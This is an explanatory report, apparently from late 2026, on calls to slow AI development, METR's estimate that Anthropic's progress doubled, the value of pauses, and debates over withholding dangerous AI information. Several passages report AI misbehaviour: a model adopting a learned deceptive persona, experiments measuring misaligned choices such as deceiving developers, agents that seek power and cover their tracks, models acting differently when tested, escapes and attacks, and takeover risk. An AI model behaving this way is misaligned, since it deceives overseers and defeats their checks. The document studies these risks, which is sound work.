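### Four leaders agree

For one day in September, Grace's guess about persuading the leaders of AI labs looked as if it might be tested. On the morning of the 12th, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and warning that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Three other lab leaders responded over the next nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path,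 although the details needed work.

Public attention probably did matter here. The essay came four days after Coxon's resignation and less than two months before the midterm elections, while legislators were asking the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. A company could sincerely fear its own models and also prefer a mild slowdown that it had helped design.

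These leaders' reactions are evidence of what they were willing to say. Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether they even agreed on what "slow" meant.

Opponents objected mainly that China would catch up. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules to suit themselves. Trump also considered the concerns exaggerated. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Nvidia supplies many of the chips that AI developers use, so it has a commercial interest in rapid growth.

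### How investors reacted

Investors had a lot to lose from a slowdown. According to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), optimism about AI had been the main driver of stock-market gains over the previous year and had kept share prices high despite a war with Iran and surging energy prices.

OpenAI delayed its stock-market listing, which is different from delaying a model. Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic continued with its own listing, and in early November it was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

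The big technology companies did not abandon their spending plans either. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of as much as $740 billion in total for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware put their total for 2025 at about $410 billion. Companies order chips and start buildings long in advance, so they would probably have spent most of this money even without the calls for a slowdown in September. Their plans for 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence of whether those calls affected investment.

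### What happened to the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence of how fast one company is improving its AI. A small team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

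Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staff and AI use, and METR interviewed roughly fifteen employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR fitted one line to the scores of models from before October 2025 and another to the scores of later models, then compared their slopes. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date when each unreleased model became available to most employees.

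The later line was 1.9 times as steep. The table shows how much this figure depends on the method, using numbers from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

| Estimate | Later pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
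| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The index also measures only tasks with a result that a computer can grade. An AI could become much better at these tasks without improving as much at deciding which problem to work on.

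METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove details that could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment for much of the conclusion.

METR took no payment, so it had less reason to flatter Anthropic than a paid consultant would. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and told readers that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said that the models might already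 have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why did it speed up?

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's own help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried many more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that handing more of AI development to AI systems is speeding up the company's work.

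Employees guessed in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The effect on the company's progress could be much smaller, because ten quick experiments can all fail, and a researcher who has finished writing code may still have to wait for a training run. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic saw "research taste", the ability to choose the right problems and spot dead ends early, as the critical bottleneck.

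After METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same one-time benefit from reasoning models a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found that reasoning models seemed to drive the acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

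This theory is partly compatible with METR's, because METR thought that factors other than AI's help were probably important in late 2025. The theories differ more about the future. Anthropic's pace should settle at the new, higher rate if it was catching up with a rival's training method, but should keep rising if AI is helping to build better AI, which then helps even more. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this continued rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

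The warnings of summer and autumn 2026 did not start the acceleration, which was already under way by April. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports Anthropic's estimates from that month that the index was rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with the model Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6.

METR's result is also weak evidence that the September calls failed. Its study ended less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay, and most of the year it measured came before the essay. New releases are weak evidence for the same reason. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that the model Google DeepMind released on 18 November was its fourth in seven weeks, but the company probably began developing at least some of these models before September. Later measurements could be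 more informative, but they may be difficult to make. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### How much does a pause slow things down?

Two weeks is about 4% of a year (2 ÷ 52), which is small compared with a doubling of pace. Suppose a company makes progress at 1.9 times its old rate but stops completely for two weeks:

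progress in a year = 50 weeks × 1.9 = 95 weeks at the old pace

Without the pause it would have made 99 weeks of progress, and at its old pace only 52. The two-week pause therefore cancels about 4 of the 47 extra weeks. The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths of pause and for METR's lower estimates, with progress in weeks at the old pace:

| Length of pause | Pace 1.1 times | Pace 1.4 times | Pace 1.9 times |
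|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 73 | 99 |
| 2 weeks | 55 | 70 | 95 |
| 4 weeks | 53 | 67 | 91 |

To cancel a 1.9-times speed-up, a company would have to stop for nearly 25 weeks a year, close to the six months that the signatories asked for in 2023. If the true figure is 1.1, a pause of less than five weeks would be enough. These calculations are illustrative and can't be used to work out how much progress Anthropic lost in 2026, because METR's estimate already covers the period of Anthropic's pause.

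The calculation probably exaggerates the delay. The companies paused only some of their training, so researchers could keep working on other projects and later resume training with better ideas. Computers freed by the pause may also have been available for other experiments. A company can also catch up afterwards by running a larger training job.

The number of weeks lost is also a poor measure of the pauses' value because it leaves out their main purpose, which was to make the models safer to train. If OpenAI's new monitoring stops an escape that would have done serious damage, the two weeks were worthwhile even if they did not slow development. Adler told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, so the companies may not have used the time as well as they could have. A better measure would be how many of the escapes and attacks seen that summer the new controls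 would have prevented.

### Why willingness did not become restraint

The four leaders who spoke out on 12 September compete for the same customers and staff. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies without letting projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. Nobody knows exactly how large that lead is, and it would shrink as American companies slowed down. A Chinese company that intended to slow down too would have no way to prove it.

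Rivalry also affects what companies will reveal. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence is fair, even to someone who wants AI to develop more slowly. But the redactions prevent rivals from seeing whether Anthropic is holding back its AI development.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. A pact to delay new models could look like a cartel even if the companies' motive were safety. This may be why Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing, and it gave the employees a reason to ask for the government's help. But antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down alone, so Sacks's challenge was fair on this point. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would impose some limits on every frontier developer.

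Nolan reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for stock market listings at valuations of around a trillion dollars. A company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to show that it can keep up with its rivals. It also has an incentive to show that its models will not attack other companies, since such attacks could lead to lawsuits and new laws. These incentives favour short pauses for security repairs over a lasting slowdown. Berkowitz thinks that slowing somewhat may only slightly reduce the historic riches at stake, in which case it would be affordable.

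Amodei and Altman both supported putting independent evaluators inside the leading labs, and METR tested a similar arrangement in its study. The study showed that outsiders with enough access can roughly estimate a company's pace. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had no access to unreleased models and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

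The study was also supposed to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This split would be one of the most useful figures for judging whether a company had slowed down, since a company could shift computing power between the two without changing its total spending. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the study midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

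## Why do some researchers decline to discuss dangerous capabilities?

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's evidence about Anthropic's progress because it did not want to help other developers go faster. Other people who work on AI keep quiet because they fear that terrorists could use what they say, or that AI systems will learn from what people write about them. Some have signed contracts that require them to keep quiet. Whether silence is useful can depend on the reason for it, which outsiders can't see.

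### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He listed more than thirty types, including film spoilers. Three matter most for dangerous technology.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of a bomb that works by splitting atoms might be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs to work out the rest. Sometimes it is enough to show that a thing can be done, as the bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb would work.

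An attention hazard arises when merely pointing at a known fact or idea raises the risk. This seems odd at first, since an attacker could already have looked the fact up. But there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker "faces a vast search task" in finding one that works. Suppose published research describes 200 possible ways to cause some disaster, only two of them would succeed, and an attacker has the money to try five. If the attacker picks at random:

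chance of trying one that works = 1 − (195 ÷ 200) × (194 ÷ 199) = 5%

Then a worried expert writes an article about the ten methods that most need a defence, and both of the workable ones are on the list. An attacker who picks five from the list does much better:

chance of trying one that works = 1 − (5 ÷ 10) × (4 ÷ 9) = 78%

The numbers are invented, but they show how an expert can help an attacker a great deal without revealing a single secret.

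Clumsy attempts at secrecy can create the same hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher who announces that an idea is too dangerous to discuss may therefore do more harm than one who changes the subject.

Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious these hazards are. He thought the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because information does so much good. He also warned that secrecy has often served special interests, and quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to secrets gives insiders status and power. Insiders are therefore poor judges of how much secrecy is necessary.

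### Fear of helping an attacker

Biologists who study dangerous viruses have worried for decades that people could misuse what they publish, and AI developers now share the worry. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* and its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 both give misuse as one of two reasons for removing text from the public version.

Withholding information about a dangerous capability helps prevent misuse only if some attacker lacks the information, would come across it if it were published, and could act on it. The information must also be hard to find elsewhere, and defenders must need it less than attackers do. With AI, the last condition is the hardest to meet, because legislators can hardly decide what to do about models that help people make weapons without knowing whether such models exist.

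One compromise is to publish the conclusion and leave out the procedure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The company acknowledged that its models may give significant help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, but said they had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. It had also changed that threshold from AI that could "significantly help" such people to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Attackers learn almost nothing from these disclosures, but outsiders can ask whether the company moved the threshold because its models were about to cross it.

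AI may also weaken the case for this kind of silence. If a capable model can do much of an attacker's searching, it would matter less whether an author had drawn attention to the right idea and more whether the model refused to help.

### Fear of speeding up AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had this fear long before today's frontier developers began redacting risk reports. It worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI wrote in its *2018 Update* (2018) that its researchers could not predict whether a better theory of alignment would also help people build more powerful AI.

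The update compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the error in a computer's calculation could be, but can't make the computer faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, which can. If a theory of alignment is like interval arithmetic, everyone should have it as soon as possible, but if it is more like probability theory, publishing it might bring dangerous AI closer.

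Silence helps only if rivals are unlikely to make the same discovery soon and the delay is worth having. MIRI accepted that its worry mattered less if existing methods were already close to human-level AI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence anyone. By that reasoning, theorists have less reason to stay silent in 2026 than they did in 2018. Companies have more reason, because their unpublished methods already work on the most capable models.

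Companies do not always act on this fear, though. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had no plans to release its internal model, Model 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the worry that release would accelerate others as one of several plausible reasons. Yet Anthropic publicly reported that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Such a score is a mild idea hazard, since rivals can learn from it that a jump of that size is possible. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams were safest when they knew nothing about each other's capabilities. But if the public also knew nothing about those capabilities, it would have no reason to ask for limits.

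### Fear of teaching AI to misbehave

Language models learn by predicting text, and some of that text describes AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained on predictions that powerful AI will have bad goals may be more likely to adopt such goals. If he is right, writing about AI catastrophes could increase the risk of one.

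Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a real case. During training, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research, probably because it had learned from transcripts the researchers published. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour. Turner told Transformer that the general problem was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism was probably real. Other researchers largely dismiss the problem.

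*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training small language models from scratch on text that differed only in what it said about AI. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers. They had written training texts about situations similar to some of these scenarios but not others.

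| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, questions with matching texts | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus texts about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus texts about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. The lower figures are more impressive. Removing discussion of AI made the models choose better, and adding good examples helped far more.

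This evidence is poor support for asking individual authors to keep quiet. The filter flagged about 9% of the training data, including science fiction and general discussion of AI, and no group of cautious researchers could remove that much. The added texts about bad behaviour totalled about 5.5 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or roughly 4 billion words. A thousand authors who each wrote a million words a year would need four years to produce that much. The added texts raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. After Tice and colleagues further trained all the models to be helpful and safe, the one with the extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. A commenter on Turner's post also doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions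 of other tokens.

The models in this experiment were much smaller than frontier models, which may learn more from a few documents, as the Claude 4 case suggests they sometimes do. Silence is also easier to defend when the subject is a particular safeguard. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told Transformer that a model with no access to discussions of security measures would have to work out how to evade them, and might make mistakes that exposed it. A precise description of how a company monitors its models could help a misbehaving AI more than many additional stories about evil robots.

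Developers choose what their models learn from, so they can deal with much of this problem without anyone having to stay silent. They can filter out the worrying texts or, as the experiment suggests, add better ones.

### Why one mistaken person can be enough

Researchers who agree that some results are too dangerous to publish can still disagree about a particular result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if each person acts on their own judgment, someone will go ahead more often than is best for everybody, even if everyone involved cares only about the common good.

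Suppose ten people independently discover the same harmful result. Each of them studies it carefully and has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. Each therefore has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, but the secret survives only if all ten do:

chance that at least one releases it = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Likewise, the person who releases a dangerous result is likely to be the one who most underestimated the danger.

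The obvious remedy is to require more people to agree. The next table shows what happens to a harmful result under different rules, and also to a useful one, if each person has a 10% chance of misjudging either:

| How many of the ten must approve | Chance a harmful result gets out | Chance a useful result gets out |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | Almost 100% |
| Two | 26% | Almost 100% |
| Six | 0.01% | 99.8% |
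| All ten | Almost 0% | 35% |

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one overcautious person can suppress something useful. A majority vote looks almost perfect here only because the calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. Colleagues who have read the same papers may all make the same mistake. If they always did, a harmful result would have a 10% chance of being released under any of these rules.

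Consulting colleagues is also difficult when the subject is secret, because asking nine of them whether an idea is too dangerous to share means sharing it with all nine. In practice, a researcher may consult only one or two, which gives up some of the benefit of a vote but still guards against one person's error of judgment.

People can also correct for the curse on their own. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that whether the curse affects an agent depends on what they know about their own fallibility. In the example, someone who knew that nine others faced the same choice could demand much stronger evidence before releasing anything. If all ten reduced their chance of error from 10% to about 1%, the chance that the result got out would fall from 65% to about 10%.

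*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the word "curse", and the objection has some merit. Whistleblowers also act alone, and if Jacob Coxon had needed a majority of Anthropic's staff to approve his warning, the public might never have seen it. The 65% figure also applies only to results that really are harmful, so the curse matters less if such results are rare.

### Written rules for keeping quiet

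MIRI adopted the best-known written policy in 2018, when it made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them, usually because MIRI expected the release to have a specific safety benefit.

MIRI had reasons other than the fear of speeding up AI. It thought that few outsiders would benefit from its half-finished ideas, and that explaining them took time. Its researchers had also noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought if they might later have to worry about whether to publish them. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The rule let them develop an idea before judging its dangers.

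MIRI expected substantial drawbacks because it would be harder to recruit people, get criticism from other scientists and show donors that its work deserved money.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the main project behind the policy had "largely failed". Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, did not know whether it failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Secrecy may have contributed, since outside critics might have found a flaw sooner, but MIRI did not publish enough to check this. At the time, most of its other research was still nondisclosed by default.

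The institute then put policy and public communication ahead of research and called candour a good default (Bourgon, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, 2024). It did so because it had lost hope of a technical solution in time and gained some hope of an international agreement to stop, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). This is a large change but not a contradiction, since someone can keep quiet about how to build a more capable AI while telling everyone that such an AI would be dangerous.

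Others have asked for shared rules for researchers, since one institute's policy doesn't restrain the other nine people in the example. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, called in 2020 for a common policy on which AI results to publish. A more recent forum proposal covers threat scenarios that AI might learn from. It would leave most discussion public but keep a scenario private if nobody had discussed it before, if only a specialist would think of it, or if it would be exceptionally horrific. Another suggestion is to make some posts visible only to logged-in users, so that programs that collect training data can't read them. None of these proposals is binding, so they rely on voluntary compliance, even from the person most inclined to publish.

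Biology and computer security have older rules for publishing dangerous findings. In 2003 a group of journal editors agreed that they might ask authors to change a paper, or refuse to publish it, if its potential harm outweighed its potential benefit. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later, often after 90 days. The deadline gives the maker a reason to repair the flaw, and publication lets everyone else learn from it.

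The security rule works best when someone can fix the problem. Anthropic followed something like it in 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested the models. About 50,000 people had access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed this in its August report, partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gap. Waiting until the filters worked did the public little harm. But nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a virus in 90 days, so a method for making one deadlier may need to stay secret for much longer. Because only some dangerous AI capabilities can be countered quickly, a single waiting period for all of them is a bad idea.

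### Telling caution from self-interest

Researchers often stay silent for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Anthropic's other stated reason for its redactions is that some text is so commercially sensitive that the public benefit would not justify revealing it. Hiding a training method both protects profits and slows down reckless rivals.

Employment contracts can also keep people from speaking. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Academics, like companies, also worry about their reputations. Bostrom notes that serious scholars may avoid a subject that attracts cranks for fear of looking like cranks themselves. They may describe their silence as prudence because that is more flattering.

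Outsiders can't be sure why text was withheld, but one useful sign is whether someone independent has seen it and is free to object. Anthropic gave METR all the text redacted from its 2025 report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of a later report that included five passages missing from the public one, and METR tried to indicate where such nonpublic evidence had affected its conclusions. Outside review is better than trusting the company alone, though GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* cautions that such risk reports still rely largely on what companies report about themselves.

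Readers can also ask whether the company could have published a less detailed account instead of withholding everything. Fear of misuse is a good reason to remove instructions, but seldom a good reason to hide that something happened. Anthropic asked its model Claude to review a draft of the August report and published the review. Claude objected that the company had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published an abstracted version. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The incident stayed redacted, so readers can't judge whether the reason was safety, commercial interest or embarrassment.

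A company that feared only for its reputation would probably hide bad news and publish good news. Anthropic's admission about the missing filters therefore counts in its favour, since few outsiders would have found out otherwise. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported a similarly awkward disclosure from OpenAI, which said it was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. That statement is weaker evidence of good faith because it could also have impressed customers.

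Other omissions are harder to explain as caution. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its security incidents, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that it thought the company had not fully answered. These included whether the three incidents Anthropic had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. A yes or no to either question would do little to help a terrorist, a rival developer or a future AI. Anthropic may not have known the answers, or its lawyers may have advised it to say as little as possible.

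## Does keeping quiet about capabilities work?

People who keep quiet about what AI can do usually hope to slow its development or keep attackers from using it. Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that this silence does more harm than good, even from the viewpoint of someone who fears an AI takeover. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team asked him to explain his views while it was deciding how much to publish about its tests of GPT-4 and other models.

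### Who learns from a published test

Christiano wanted evaluators to share the tasks they set for AI models, the results, and a frank account of the models' strengths and weaknesses. He was thinking mainly of language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps.

People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so they learn little from a published test, but a legislator can learn a great deal from one. Christiano also thought that the most enthusiastic developers were already running short of chips and trained scientists, so more excitement would not speed them up much. In his view, policy depends more on whether people agree about the facts.

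He expected better information to reduce the risk in several ways. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Governments are unlikely to act on a danger they have not heard of. Even a careful company can fail if, for example, it wrongly believes its model cannot tell a test from real use.

### Losing a day now to gain time later

Publishing can still speed AI up by attracting investment. Christiano thought this speedup mattered less than people feared because of overhang, the accumulation of cheap improvements that nobody has made yet. If companies spend billions on making language models larger but only millions on turning them into agents, cheap improvements to agents accumulate. Making some of them early speeds up progress now but slows it later, because fewer remain.

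He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and he found anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. He also guessed that a day is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because safety researchers can then study the dangerous systems themselves and governments pay more attention. If a day now is worth 1 and c is the number of days returned later:

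net value of speeding up by one day = 2c − 1

At his guess of c = 0.5, the gain and the loss cancel out. The table also shows what happens if a later day is worth the same as a day now, or four times as much:

| Days returned later (c) | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
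| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano calls this trade ambiguous in one passage and probably positive in another. These views are compatible if a later day is worth more than twice as much as an earlier one, which he thought was often true.

The value of c can also be negative, which means that a speed-up now causes a further speed-up later. Christiano pointed out that c must average zero across all forms of progress, because speeding everything up by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. He put c above zero for better software and well below zero for better or more plentiful chips, so the argument does not justify building more chip factories.

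He thought overhang made publishing less harmful than it looked, but he did not offer it as a reason to hurry. He thought the world would be safer if someone had spent $250 million on training GPT-4 in 2012, because making models much larger would then have become prohibitively expensive. By 2023, though, he thought faster progress was harmful on balance, and he strongly discouraged people from improving agents as a way to make AI safer.

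The number with the weakest support in the calculation is c. A successful product brings in money and recruits, which could make the next one arrive sooner. Christiano knew of this objection and thought the previous ten years of AI counted against it, but he did not present the evidence. A preliminary comparison of advances in AI and other technologies found no sign that a large advance slowed later progress, which would put c near zero, but the dataset was small and probably incomplete.

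Events since 2023 have not helped Christiano's case. Companies invested heavily in agents, yet METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that Christiano now expects AI to make progress faster still. But c could still be above zero, because the acceleration might have been sharper without the early investment. Christiano had also foreseen that AI would do much of the research, and thought this would make later time more valuable but harder to win back, so that the two effects would cancel. In the table, for example, the value stays at zero if c falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while the worth of a later day rises from two to four.

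The same reasoning applies in reverse to a pause. A reply to *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* points out that progress may partly catch up afterwards, so powerful AI would arrive later but the most dangerous period would be shorter. On Christiano's guesses, a one-day pause gains a day now but loses half a day later, when time is worth twice as much, so the net gain is again zero.

### Are the benefits five to ten times the costs?

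Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are five to ten times the cost of the faster progress it causes. He also thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% and better understanding would cut it by a fifth:

benefit = 10% × 0.2 = 2 percentage points

cost = 2 ÷ 10 to 2 ÷ 5 = 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points

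The risk would then fall from 10% to between 8.2% and 8.4%. The starting figures are only an example, but they show how small he thought the downside was.

Besides overhang, his guess rests on the view that few things can change the pace of AI much. Progress depends on chips, money, trained people, ideas and demand. He complained that the causes people blame for speeding AI up would together explain "way more than 100%" of the variation in its pace. Useful ideas also tend to occur to several people at once. The idea of having a model write out its reasoning step by step, now called chain of thought, appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. A researcher who kept it secret would have delayed it by weeks at most.

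Nobody has measured the benefits or the harms, so the ratio could be far lower, especially if legislators ignore published tests. Christiano was also defending the work of an organisation he had founded. He acknowledged it might look suspicious that all his arguments favoured the same conclusion, but said he had supported the evaluation project because he already believed in its benefits. That explanation is reasonable, but his estimate is still not independent.

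The assumption that developers already know what their models can do looks weaker now. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that he never wanted people to "underestimate the AI" again (Patel, *Noam Brown*, 2026). If insiders misjudge their own models, they can also learn from published tests. They might respond by improving security or by investing more, so the potential benefit and harm of publishing are both greater.

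### How his expectations have held up

In 2023 Christiano thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The agents he had in mind break a task into steps that people can understand, and at each step do what they predict a person would approve of. Developers would not have to train them to maximise a measurable score, so they would be less likely to learn to cheat for a higher one, which researchers call reward hacking. He thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared.

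Three years later, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that developers now train agents to get as much reward as they can. Such training could lead an agent to seek power and cover its tracks, and he thought the summer's incidents suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility". His forecast that agents would be safe in practice has therefore done badly. The design he had hoped for has been tested less, because companies added training that he thought agents could do without. The forecast's failure still matters for his argument about publishing, because he had worried less about speeding up agents than about speeding up other kinds of AI.

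Christiano's warning about tests has held up better. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a November lecture in which he said that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit what the evaluator seems to want. This is close to the mistake he had feared careful developers would make. It also makes published tests less useful, since a model that behaves well only when watched will produce reassuring results.

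He had expected information about capabilities to be a major influence on policy unless a dramatic warning came first, such as an AI taking over a data centre. The attack on Hugging Face was smaller than that, but it seems to have changed more minds than any published test. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* calls it the incident that "broke the vibes" among researchers who had been optimistic weeks earlier, though this is one writer's impression of online discussion. People outside the companies had to know about the attack before it could change their minds, so it doesn't support keeping quiet about capabilities.

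In November 2026 Christiano, speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board, asked AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time if development did not slow (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). In September he had put the one-year risk at 4%, but warned that the estimate was not stable.

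His main reason was the risk of theft. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He thought better security would take months, possibly six to twelve. Until then, a company that slowed down because its model had become dangerous could lose its methods to a thief who did not slow down. He accepted that few people shared his view.

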